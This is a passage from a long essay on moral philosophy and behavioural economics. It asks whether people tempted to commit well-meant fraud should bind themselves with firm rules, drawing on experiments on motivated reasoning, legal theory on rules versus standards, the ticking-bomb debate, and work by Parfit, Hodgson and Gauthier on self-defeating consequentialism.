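Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people were just too lazy or impatient to click. They asked each chooser to open one of two folders, so that finding out took no more effort than not finding out. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Still, 53% of choosers preferred not to know. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with a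 children's hospital in place of the stranger.

| Experiment | Selfish choices when people knew the harm | Selfish choices when they could avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |

The first two experiments were small. The original comparison used 35 people, and Larson and Capra recruited 54 students, only half of whom made choices. Ahumada and colleagues used 213 people and found almost the same gap as the original, but the typical effect is probably smaller. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined results from 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When people could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

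The people who didn't click avoided learning something that would have made it harder to take the money, without convincing themselves of anything false. A manager can do the same by not asking what would happen to her lenders if the rescue failed, or whether there is an honest way to raise the money. Her calculation then leaves out the facts that would have changed the answer, even if it contains no mistakes.

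### Believing what suits us

People also change how they judge the facts they do have. Ahumada and colleagues repeated an experiment by Christine Exley in which participants put a value on a risky donation to charity. Exley's participants valued it about 10 percentage points lower when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a certain donation to the same charity. They gave the same risk more weight when it gave them a reason to keep the money. In the replication, the difference was about 5 points.

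They also repeated an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues. Each participant could take tokens from a partner, who might have accepted a side payment that made everyone's tokens worth less. Some participants could take up to eight tokens and others only two. The partners didn't know which limit applied, so it couldn't have affected how honestly they behaved. In the original study, people who could take eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment. The replication found a difference of 22.5 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reproduce a second finding, that people who could take more also thought worse of partners in general.

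In the replication, people who used one kind of excuse were no more likely to use the others. This is weak evidence about character, because everyone made all their decisions in a single session. Still, it gives little support to the idea that someone who has resisted one kind of self-deception is generally immune.

The experiment closest to Yudkowsky's premise tests the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves so they can deceive others more effectively. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated the chance that they had come in the top two of their group of four, and the experimenters paid them in a way that rewarded honest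 estimates.

Accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who didn't expect to persuade anyone put their chances at 57.8% on average, and people who did put theirs at 62.0%. This difference was barely significant, and it isn't significant without one unusually modest participant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 54.4% against 60.8%. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others, and that they looked for information in ways likely to bring good news.

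The extra confidence helped people in the interviews. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people partly random feedback beforehand, so that luck made some more confident than others. Each additional point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point. The advantage didn't appear when the interviewers had first taken a short course in spotting lies.

A founder who has to reassure lenders, staff and donors has this incentive every day. A shift of 4 to 6 points is small, but it can change a close decision. The charity treasurer's secret investment was worth making only if its chance of success was above about 91%. If he would otherwise have estimated 88%, but has talked himself into believing 92%, he will go ahead.

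### Small lies and shared lies

Lying may also get easier with practice. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of coins. A false answer could benefit the adviser, the partner or both. BioEdge reports that dishonesty grew over 60 rounds, but only when it benefited the liar. In the 25 participants whose brains the researchers scanned, activity in the amygdala, a region that processes emotion, declined as the lies went on. Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, gave the example of cheating on one's taxes, which feels bad the first time but less bad the second, so there is less to hold a person back. If she is right, the compunction that Hare relied on weakens with repeated dishonesty.

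This result is less secure than the one about avoiding information. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who took no part in the study, says in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the brain findings need replicating in a larger sample. Research on dishonesty has also had serious failures. In 2021 a journal retracted a well-known 2012 paper after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. The paper had claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Dan Ariely, a co-author of both that paper and the jar study, has denied fabricating data. An earlier finding by Ariely and others, that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, failed to replicate in a large 2018 study across many laboratories. Together these failures remove the best-known evidence that a timely moral reminder keeps people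 honest, though neither shows anything wrong with the jar study.

An altruist who cheats usually means to benefit others. A 2021 meta-analysis by Margarita Leib and colleagues, with almost 11,000 participants, reviewed experiments in which people could lie together for a shared gain. People lied more when their partners lied, and more as the task went on. The jar study is therefore not the only evidence that dishonesty grows over time, and it grows even when a partner also gains. But groups lied less when someone outside the group would lose by it. That should hold back a founder who is thinking of spending his customers' deposits if he thinks they would lose something, but he may not think so if he is sure he will pay them back.

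### From a dollar to a grave choice

Laboratory experiments with a few dollars or euros at stake don't show how a committed altruist reasons about a grave choice. Someone who would readily give a stranger $5 doesn't need an excuse to keep $6. When much more depends on a decision, people may think longer, check their facts and ask for advice. But they may also want a particular answer much more, and use the extra time to find arguments for it. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

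The experiments show that many ordinary people who want to be decent will avoid or bend the facts for the sake of a dollar. They don't show that everyone does. In Vu and colleagues' analysis, 60% of people chose to find out how their decision would affect others. An altruist may care little about money but a great deal about whether his life's work succeeds, and nobody has shown that wanting this success distorts judgment less than wanting money does.

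Ellison's account of how she gradually changed at Alameda resembles the pattern in the jar study, but one cooperating witness's story can't show how common the pattern is.

### Why not just correct for the bias?

An act consequentialist can accept that people make motivated errors and still ask why the remedy should be a rule. If the manager knows that she leans towards hiding losses, she can correct her estimate for that and act on the result. Yudkowsky considers this reply in *Ethical Injunctions*, where he imagines that someone who has learned about corrupted hardware could redo the calculation with that in mind, and rob the bank if robbing it still seems right. He responds, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?"

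Suppose hiding the loss would do 15 units of harm, but the manager's wish to save her company adds 40 units to her estimate, so she expects it to do 25 units of good. If she subtracted 40, she would get the right answer. But she has to judge the size of her own bias, and she can see that any correction below 25 will let her go ahead. If she subtracts 10, she still expects 15 units of good, and she now believes she has corrected for her bias.

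Correction can still help. Friedman's security officials became more accurate after reading about overconfidence for two minutes. But they were answering survey questions, and had little reason to prefer one answer to another. The manager needs evidence about her bias other than how unbiased she feels. She could compare her past forecasts for the company with what happened, or ask someone who would gain nothing from the lie.

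The manager could also check whether her past exceptions have tended to suit her. Yudkowsky says that people who think they have outgrown their moral rules always seem to argue for less strictness, never for more. This is only his impression, but people can check it against their own record. If she has revised her principles ten times, and random errors were equally likely to push each revision for or against her interests, the chance that all ten would suit her is about 1 in 1,000. Her old principles may have been too strict, but she should look for better evidence of that than her relief at loosening them.

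Yudkowsky warns people not to wait until they are tempted before deciding whether they know better than their ethics. The manager could follow this advice by fixing the size of her correction in advance, say by subtracting 50 units from the estimated value of any secret plan that helps her company. Her estimate of 25 then becomes −25, and she drops the plan. This is close to a rule, but unlike a flat prohibition it leaves room for very large gains. It works only if knowing about the correction doesn't change her estimates. If she still wants to hide the loss, she can find reasons to think that the plan would do 60 units of good instead of 25. She can't get around a flat rule against hiding losses by raising her estimate, though she may still persuade herself that her plan doesn't really count as hiding one.

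## Should a rule state its exceptions or have none?

The wording of a rule affects how easily people can argue their way around it. A manager who has resolved to "be open with lenders" can tell herself that leaving out one bad loan is still fairly open. If her rule is "never send a lender a figure I know to be false", she has much less room to argue. But following a precise rule will sometimes be wrong, and she may want to write in exceptions in advance. Legislatures face the same choice whenever they make a law, so much of the best work on it comes from legal theory.

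### A speed limit and "drive reasonably"

A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 55 mph, depends on a few easily checked facts and does not allow whoever applies it to weigh other considerations. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves that weighing to the person applying it.

The speed limit is meant to prevent accidents, but it fits that purpose only roughly. It is over-inclusive because it forbids some conduct that endangers almost nobody, such as driving at 65 on a dry, empty road. It is also under-inclusive, since a driver going 50 in thick fog obeys the limit and may still kill a pedestrian. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, makes the same point about a minimum driving age of sixteen.

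"Drive reasonably" would lead drivers to the right speed on the empty road and in the fog if everyone applied it well. But a driver who is late for work may sincerely think that 75 is reasonable. A police officer who stops him has to decide what speed was safe, and he can dispute her judgment. With a speed limit, she only has to measure his speed.

"Never use customers' deposits" and "handle customers' money responsibly" differ in the same way. The first forbids an exchange from borrowing deposits for an hour to cover a delayed bank transfer, even if the money is certain to be repaid. It also doesn't forbid an exchange from lying about how secure the deposits are. The second permits the loan and forbids the lie, but a founder who believes he has enough assets to repay everyone, as Bankman-Fried says FTX always had, can think he is obeying it while he spends the deposits.

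### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Drafters do this for a rule before anyone acts, while courts do it for a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write. To set a speed limit, for example, drafters first have to study roads and accidents. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" takes more work to apply, because drivers, officers and judges have to decide what is reasonable each time.

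Suppose a rule costs 1,000 units to write and 1 unit to apply to each case, and a standard costs 50 units to write and 20 to apply. For n cases, the totals are

rule: 1,000 + n,
standard: 50 + 20n.

The rule and the standard cost the same at 50 cases. The rule is cheaper if there are more cases, and the standard is cheaper if there are fewer. For the rule to be cheaper, the cases also have to be similar, or what the drafters learn about one won't help with the next.

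Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from whether the law is a rule. A speed limit could vary with rain, traffic and time of day, and it would still be a rule, because the drafters would have settled everything beforehand. How well a rule fits its purpose therefore depends partly on how much work the drafters do and how much detail people can remember.

This analysis is awkward for anyone who wants firm rules in a crisis, because emergencies are rare and varied and so look like cases for a standard. An executive who thinks her situation is unprecedented could argue that nobody could have written a sensible rule for it, and that she should decide now, when she has the facts.

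Her argument leaves out the harm from applying the standard badly. Judges who decide what counts as reasonable driving see many accidents, and higher courts correct their mistakes. The executive has had no such practice. She is also judging her own conduct in a hurry and wants a particular answer, whereas a court judges someone else's conduct after the fact.

Real emergencies may be rare, but apparent ones are much more common, as they were for the careful manager tempted to hide losses. Apparent emergencies also have enough in common to suit a rule: the company is in trouble, there is little time, and the plan requires secrecy. A rule for emergencies takes a lot of work to write only if it has to get every one of them right, so the author of "don't hide losses" doesn't need to study every possible emergency.

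Kaplow's costs therefore don't settle the matter. The executive should use a standard if she could reliably recognise real emergencies, but she should have the blunt rule if she usually mistakes ordinary trouble for an emergency, however rare real emergencies are.

### Reasons to leave other reasons out

Schauer describes rules as entrenched generalisations. For example, "Driving faster than 55 is dangerous" is a generalisation that is sometimes false. People turn it into a rule when they treat it as a reason to slow down even where it is false. Someone who slows down only when speed is dangerous is using it as a rule of thumb.

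Schauer places sophisticated act consequentialists between these two. They decide each case on its merits, but they count the value of having a rule as one of those merits. He calls this rule-sensitive particularism.

Schauer defends entrenched rules by counting mistakes. Suppose one procedure makes six moral mistakes in a thousand cases and another makes ten. The first may be a rigid rule whose six mistakes are obvious to everyone. But someone who cites one of the six as proof that people should be free to set the rule aside is, he says, like a gambler who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is likelier than seven. (The comparison assumes that the mistakes are about equally serious.)

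The philosopher Joseph Raz explained how a rule could keep someone from reopening the question each time. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a friend offers Ann an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She has had a long, upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment, so she refuses without weighing the offer. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment, even though it doesn't make the investment any worse.

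A manager could treat her rule against hiding losses in the same way. She would leave the good of saving the company out of her decision, rather than give honesty great weight and then compare the two.

Exclusionary reasons usually exclude only some considerations. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that obligations can still be defeated on Raz's view. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and an elderly relative urgently needs help, the relative's need may defeat the promise. But the promise presumably excludes your preference for staying at home.

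A rule against fraud has to exclude from consideration both personal gain and the good that the money is expected to do. Otherwise it won't restrain an altruist who wants the money for other people. The philosopher Noam Gur has argued against Raz that it is unreasonable to ignore valid reasons completely. This objection is strong when people can tell which of their reasons are valid, but much weaker for a founder under pressure, who mostly can't tell.

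Schauer himself raises a difficulty for personal rules. He thinks rules mainly divide up the power to decide, and have little or no role when the same person both makes and applies them. Unlike a police officer, who can't repeal a speed limit, the manager can repeal her own rule whenever she likes.

But Schauer also says that someone may reasonably prevent herself in advance from making certain calculations, for fear of underestimating her own errors. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, explains that the earlier decision might be better because people may judge consequences better when writing a general rule than when deciding a particular case. A manager writing her rule in a good year, with nothing to hide, is better placed to judge than she will be in the week when the loans fall due.

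### Right to issue, right to break

Even when a rule is a good one, it can be rational to issue it without an exception and also rational for someone subject to it to break it. This conflict is Alexander's main subject, and Alexander and Sherwin (2001) argue in *The Rule of Rules* that it cannot be resolved.

Suppose an industry body is writing a rule about hiding losses. It expects managers to see 9 real exceptions and 49.5 false ones in every 1,000 temptations. A lie does 3 units of good in each real exception and 1 unit of harm in each false one. If the body permits exceptions, the total is

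9 × 3 − 49.5 × 1 = −22.5,

so it should permit none. Yet in each of the 9 real cases, breaking the rule would do 3 units of good.

For most managers, though, the gap is narrower than this suggests. The managers in the 9 real cases usually can't distinguish themselves from the others. Each manager sees an apparent exception that has about a 15% chance of being real, so the expected value of lying is 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.4. A manager who takes this into account should follow the rule for the same reason the industry body issued it. Franck suspects in *Comments on Larry Alexander* that the gap is a starker problem in theory than in practice, and he is probably right about managers like these.

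The gap matters more when someone has much better evidence than whoever wrote the rule could count on. A driver speeding to hospital with a badly bleeding passenger knows she has an emergency. The legislature might still leave out an exception for emergencies, because too many other drivers would claim it.

Alexander argues that a rule with the exception "unless breaking it would be better, even counting the value of the rule" would have almost no value as a rule, because following it would just mean doing whatever one thinks best. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* gives the example of an authority that announces "stop at intersections" but adds that this is only well-informed advice. People would then use their own judgment at each intersection.

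Schauer prefers rules with a fixed weight. People should obey such a rule unless the reasons against it are strong enough, and they should not give it less weight because its usual purpose seems irrelevant in a particular case. He thinks people who reassess their own authority will usually decide that they should have more of it. People following the rule should look only briefly for overriding reasons. A manager who always subtracts 50 units from the estimated value of a secret plan is following a rule close to this kind.

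Alexander points out that the fixed weight doesn't stop the rule from conflicting with the best results either. If the rule has a weight of 50 and breaking it would really do 30 units more good than keeping it, the rule still requires the manager to obey, even though disobeying would have better results.

Someone then has to decide whether to punish people who break a good rule for good reasons. Punishing all of them would deter the most breaches, but Schauer doubts that many societies could bring themselves to do it. He suggests punishing only the breaches that turn out to be unjustified, but very severely. If an official gains 1 unit for breaking a rule when he is right and loses 20 when he is wrong, he should break it only if he is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure that he is right.

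Alexander objects that this would still let through too many people who are wrongly convinced they are right. The overconfidence of security officials in Friedman's study makes this a serious worry. Alexander is also uncomfortable with punishing people severely for honest mistakes.

### The ticking bomb

The most familiar test of a rule without exceptions is the ticking-bomb case. A bomb will soon go off in a crowded city. The police hold a man who knows where it is and refuses to say, and torturing him is the only way to find out in time.

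Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, argues that the ticking-bomb case forces people to admit that torture is sometimes legitimate. The urgency of a war on terrorism then tends to lead them to favour torture in real cases, where much less is certain. Kleinig, in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, observes that the case can also be read as counting against torture in practice, because its conditions are so strict that perhaps no actual torture meets them.

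Three ways of writing the rule give the decision to different people.

| Design | Who decides | When | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without exceptions | The legislature | Long before any emergency | A real bomb goes off |
| Ban with torture warrants | A judge | Just before the torture | The judge approves the torture of people who know nothing, and officials ask more often |
| Ban with open disobedience | The interrogator, and then the public | During the emergency and again afterwards | The interrogator is wrong, or a frightened public excuses him |

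A person can support a ban on torture without exceptions even if he doesn't think torture is wrong in every imaginable case. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but thinks the moral case against it can't plausibly be absolutist. Schauer imagines someone who believes torture is wrong except when the victim is himself a torturer. This person might still support a total ban, because more people would then comply with the prohibition he cares about, which is the one against torturing people who aren't torturers.

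There is some evidence from experience for this strategy. Mayerfeld notes that no one defends torture as a general practice, and that states which torture have always claimed to do so only in limited circumstances. An interview in Transcend's *Can Torture Ever Be Moral?* describes agents who were grateful for a concession that torture could be permissible, because it made them feel they could torture without doing wrong. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how an exception meant for one imaginary case can comfort people in quite different ones.

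The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed torture warrants in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002). An interrogator would have to persuade a judge beforehand, much as police do to search a house, and the judge could authorise only non-lethal torture. Dershowitz thought officials facing a ticking bomb would torture anyway, and that it would be better done openly and under supervision.

Suppose officials request 100 warrants and only 2 of the cases are real ticking bombs. A judge who approves 90% of the real cases and 20% of the others will authorise

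2 × 0.90 + 98 × 0.20 = 1.8 + 19.6 = 21.4

acts of torture, of which about 20 are mistakes. Whether this is better than a flat ban depends on what officials would have done without warrants. If they would have tortured 40 people in secret, and the warrants replace all of that, there is less torture. If they would have tortured 5, there is far more. Kleinig expects any official approval to weaken the moral constraints on torture, which would push the number of requests up.

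Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, keeps the absolute ban on torture but accepts that officials may sometimes have to break it in a catastrophe. Society then decides how to respond. Prosecutors could decline to bring charges, a jury could acquit or a president could grant a pardon. According to the law blog post *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), Gross thinks that the public should pardon or even praise an official whose torture was morally justified.

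Gross thinks it is better for society to ratify an act later than for a judge to approve it beforehand. Afterwards, people may know whether there was a bomb and whether the man knew anything about it. The official must also act without knowing whether he will be forgiven. Like Schauer's severe penalties, that gives him a reason to be very sure, and it leaves the ban in place for everyone else.

But the official's willingness to risk prison shows only that he is sincere. A mistaken zealot may be more willing to take that risk than a careful official who is right. People may also judge him by how frightened they were rather than by what he had reason to believe. And if he was mistaken, he tortured a man for nothing, and a later verdict cannot undo that.

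Officials can still face this choice under a ban without exceptions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a legal system which permits torture corrupts itself. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, replies that his argument is about law, and that an official willing to sacrifice the law might still be justified in torturing. The best rule can therefore still forbid the best act, and Gross's proposal is a way of dealing with people who think they face such a case.

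### Writing a rule against fraud

A founder can use any of the three designs for a personal rule about his customers' money.

He could resolve never to use his customers' deposits. He then has nothing to decide when the company gets into trouble. The risk is that the company fails when a secret loan from the deposits would have saved it, but his customers bear little of that risk because their money is still there.

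A consequentialist who wants a written exception should make it depend on facts that other people can check. Schauer describes an American law that requires police officers to get a court order before electronic surveillance, except in emergencies that involve national security or organised crime. An officer may think, perhaps rightly, that some other case is just as urgent, but Schauer would be reluctant to let her add it to the list. An exception for cases where "enough lives are at stake", by contrast, requires someone to judge whether enough are. Hooker's rule about disasters raises the same difficulty unless the code also specifies who may declare a disaster.

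A founder could adopt a rule modeled on Dershowitz's torture warrant, which a judge must approve: "I will not use deposits unless an outside director approves in writing first". This is better than deciding alone, but the director will probably hear only the founder's side, as the judge might hear only the interrogator's. The director also has no right to give away other people's money.

The customers are in a better position to approve the loan. If the founder tells them what he wants to do with their deposits and they freely agree, he isn't defrauding them. If he can't ask because they would refuse, that is evidence against his plan. There is no similar exception for false balance sheets, since a lender who knew the figures were false wouldn't be deceived.

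Under Gross's model, the founder would resolve to tell his customers and the regulator on the day he broke the rule, and to accept the penalty. This suits some kinds of wrongdoing. Daniel Ellsberg copied and leaked the Pentagon Papers in secret, then gave himself up to face charges after the disclosure had achieved its purpose. But if a founder announced that he had moved customers' deposits into a failing hedge fund, customers would rush to withdraw their money and his plan would collapse.

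He might therefore prefer to confess later, once the hedge fund has recovered and he can repay everyone. But if he can choose when to confess, he can keep postponing it while the losses grow, and the customers can't judge what he did until it is too late to withdraw their money. A promise to be open about breaking the rule restrains him only if he has to disclose the breach immediately, since very few frauds could continue after that.

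## Can aiming at the best outcome defeat itself?

Most of the reasons given so far for firm rules depend on people making mistakes. But someone who never miscalculates can still get bad results by always trying to do what is best, because other people respond to what they know about him.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives an example about self-interest. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver stops, and the man offers her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. She can see this, so she drives off and he spends the night in the desert. Resolving to pay wouldn't help, because he knows he wouldn't do it. He would have been better off as a man who keeps his promises even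 when doing so is worse for him.

### Indirect and direct self-defeat

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. It is directly self-defeating when people achieve those aims less well even though they all succeed in doing what the theory requires. The theory that everyone should do what is best for himself is indirectly self-defeating for the man in the desert. He suffers because of the kind of person he is, though none of his acts is a mistake by his own standard.

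Parfit thinks consequentialism is probably indirectly self-defeating too, if everyone follows it in the most obvious way. He imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also remain prone to self-deception.

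Parfit denies that consequentialism is refuted if aiming at the best outcome leads to worse results. As Railton also argued, consequentialism can favour other dispositions when they have better results. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor's advice was still good.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* objects that choosing dispositions may be no easier than choosing acts, because whatever makes people fail at doing what a theory recommends can also make them fail at adopting the dispositions it recommends. A founder who misjudges whether a fraud would do good may also misjudge whether he would do more good over his life as someone willing to commit fraud. This makes "choose the best character" less useful as advice, though it doesn't show that consequentialism is false. The founder may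 do better to copy a kind of character that has worked well for other people.

Parfit's worry about pure do-gooders is also about what would happen if everyone were one. He says that since most people are not pure do-gooders and never will be, it may make the world better if a few are. An unusual altruist can therefore accept Parfit's argument and remain a pure do-gooder. He has more reason to worry about the desert case, where one man's own disposition was enough to leave him stranded.

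### People who want the same thing

The standard example of direct self-defeat is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two people separately about a crime they committed together. If both confess, each gets 10 years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Each prisoner saves himself two years by confessing, whatever the other does. Two self-interested prisoners will therefore both confess and serve 10 years instead of 2, though neither has made a mistake. Parfit thinks dilemmas like this are rare between two people but very common in large groups. When fishermen are overfishing the sea, for instance, each gains by catching more, even though they all end up worse off if everyone does so.

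Now suppose both prisoners want to minimize the *total* number of years they serve. Staying silent cuts the total from 20 to 12 if the other prisoner confesses, and from 12 to 4 if the other stays silent. So both stay silent, and the dilemma disappears.

Parfit shows that people who share one impartial aim never have to disobey consequentialism to produce the best possible outcome. If their acts together produce that outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so each of them has done what consequentialism requires. Consequentialism therefore can't be directly self-defeating.

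People who all follow act utilitarianism may still miss the best result. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The outcome is worth 10 if both press, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Suppose neither presses. Whiff could not have done better, because pressing alone would have reduced the total to 0, and the same goes for Poof. Both have done the right thing according to act utilitarianism, but the outcome is worth 4 less than if both had pressed. Regan calls the theory indeterminate, meaning that everyone can follow it successfully and end up with either the 10 or the 6.

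Guessing what the other will do may not help. If Whiff puts the chance that Poof will press at x, then pressing is worth 10x and not pressing is worth 6(1 − x), so he should press only if x is above 37.5%. Poof reasons in the same way about Whiff. If each expects the other to be cautious, neither will press, and the outcome will be worth 6 instead of 10.

In Regan's solution, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate. Each then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof know that they are both cooperators, they press their buttons. If Poof won't cooperate and is going to leave his button alone, Whiff should leave his alone too. He might not do that if he followed the rule that would be best for everyone to follow.

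The easiest way for people to find out whether others will cooperate is to ask them, but this works only if they can believe the answers.

### Could utilitarians believe each other?

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that if everyone applied act utilitarianism perfectly, and knew that everyone else did too, nobody would learn anything from what others said. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?"* sets out his argument step by step. A speaker in this society would tell the truth only when that had the best results, and telling the truth would do good only if the listener expected to hear it. But he would have no reason to expect it unless he thought the speaker had a reason to tell it, and she would have no reason to tell it unless he already expected it. Each reason depends on the other, so neither person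 would have one to begin with.

Promises fail in the same way. A promise is worth keeping only if someone relies on it, and nobody will rely on it unless they already have a reason to think the speaker will keep it. Hodgson concluded that perfect act utilitarians would lose the benefits of communicating and making plans, and would do worse than people who followed ordinary moral rules.

Peter Singer replied that a speaker has some reason to tell the truth even if the listener is as likely to disbelieve her as to believe her. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a stranger asks her which of ten buses goes to the station. If she names the right one, he has a 50% chance of catching it. If she names a wrong one, he catches the right bus only if he disbelieves her and then happens to pick it from the other nine, a chance of about 6%. He can work this out, so he has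 a reason to believe her.

The handout's reply is that some questions have only two possible answers. If someone asks whether there is a late train on Mondays, a false "no" and a true "yes" give them the same 50% chance of being right, so the circularity returns.

David Lewis's reply, in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972), doesn't depend on the number of answers. In his example, two utilitarians in separate rooms each have a red button and a green one, and things go well only if they press the same colour. One sends the other the message "I pressed red." Hodgson would say the second has no reason to believe it. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thinks Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians know only what his description of the case includes. If they also know that people in their society tell the truth in such situations, the second has a reason to press red, and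 the first has a reason to send a true message.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this begs the question, because Lewis's utilitarians can have these expectations only if they can already tell the truth and keep agreements. The objection has some force if Hodgson was asking how a society of perfect utilitarians could begin to communicate, but much less if he was asking whether people who already talk to each other would have to stop once they all became utilitarians. Real utilitarians learn a language from parents who mostly tell them the truth, so they have plenty of evidence about what to expect.

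In *Consequentialism and Promises*, Liberman (2020) agrees that existing conventions let act consequentialists escape the circle, but points out that a useful convention of promising doesn't give them a reason to keep a particular promise when breaking it would do more good. Singer suggested that utilitarians could treat a promise as a sincere prediction: "I expect to do this, because I now think it will be best." According to the handout, this would probably be less useful than an ordinary promise, since the prediction changes whenever the speaker's opinion does. It certainly wouldn't have helped the man in the desert, because the driver already knew what the man would think best once he was home.

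### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The man in the desert needed to be a different sort of person, and Gauthier (1986) argues in *Morals by agreement* that self-interest gives people a reason to become that sort of person. He calls someone who always does what is best for himself a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, even when cheating would benefit him more.

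When constrained maximisers think they are dealing with a cheat, they pursue their own interests like anyone else. They also insist on roughly fair terms. Gauthier thinks terms are fair when they keep the largest relative concession anyone has to make as small as possible. The argument assumes that both sides have something to gain from cooperating, so it applies less well to people of very unequal power.

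Gauthier holds only that this disposition is rational under certain conditions, as McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes. The conditions can be put in a formula. Two people meet, and each can cooperate or cheat. The first person's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | c | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 1 | d |

A player does best by cheating a cooperator, which scores 1. Mutual cooperation (c) is better than mutual cheating (d), and cooperating with a cheat is worst.

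Three more numbers describe how well people can read one another. When two constrained maximisers meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, q is the chance that he mistakes the cheat for a cooperator and loses everything. The share of constrained maximisers in the population is r. If people don't cooperate and nobody is fooled, each gets d. The average payoffs are then

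constrained: d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)qd,
straightforward: d + rq(1 − d).

The constrained maximiser gains c − d whenever he finds a partner like himself, and loses d whenever a cheat fools him. The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − d whenever he fools a cooperator. Comparing the two payoffs, the constrained disposition does better when

p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/(r(c − d)).

The left-hand side measures how good cooperators are at finding each other compared with how often cheats deceive them. The first term on the right measures temptation, as what a cheat gains from a successful deception divided by what two cooperators gain from working together. The second term measures the danger from cheats, which rises with the number of cheats per cooperator and with how much a victim loses.

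With c = 2/3, d = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p has to be more than three times q. If cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and cheats fool them 20% of the time, p/q is 4. A constrained maximiser then averages 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If the figures are 60% and 30%, p/q is 2, and the straightforward maximiser does better, averaging 0.43 against 0.38.

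The threshold also depends on how many people are constrained maximisers. It rises from 3 to 11 if only 10% are, and falls to about 2.1 if 90% are. With these payoffs it can't fall below 2, however many people cooperate, because having more cooperators also means having more people to cheat.

### Why not just seem trustworthy?

An obvious objection is that it would pay even better to *look* like a constrained maximiser and cheat anyway. Suppose that cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time, and that one perfect impostor passes for a cooperator just as often. With the same payoffs, he averages

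1/3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.60,

which easily beats the honest cooperator's 0.43.

Gauthier replies that people are translucent, or partly transparent. Others can judge their characters better than by guessing, though not with the certainty possible in Parfit's desert. Someone who means to cheat will probably give himself away often enough to lose good partners, and cooperators have good reason to get better at spotting him. So for most people, being trustworthy is the most reliable way to seem trustworthy.

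This is a claim about how well people detect cheats, and it is probably truer of friends and colleagues than of strangers who deal with each other online. FTX's customers left billions of dollars with Bankman-Fried, who, if Ellison's testimony is right, never accepted the rules against lying and stealing that they were relying on. The self-deception Yudkowsky describes makes cheats even harder to detect. Gauthier's argument shows that honesty can be in someone's interest when people read each other well enough, but not that it is in every good liar's interest.

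Others doubt that people can choose their dispositions as the argument requires. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) reports that this part of Gauthier's theory has met with the most scepticism, and that he doesn't say how straightforward maximisers would turn themselves into constrained ones. Nobody can become trustworthy just by deciding to. But Parfit notes that people can change their motives gradually, for example by forming habits or changing their work, and most people don't start out as straightforward maximisers anyway.

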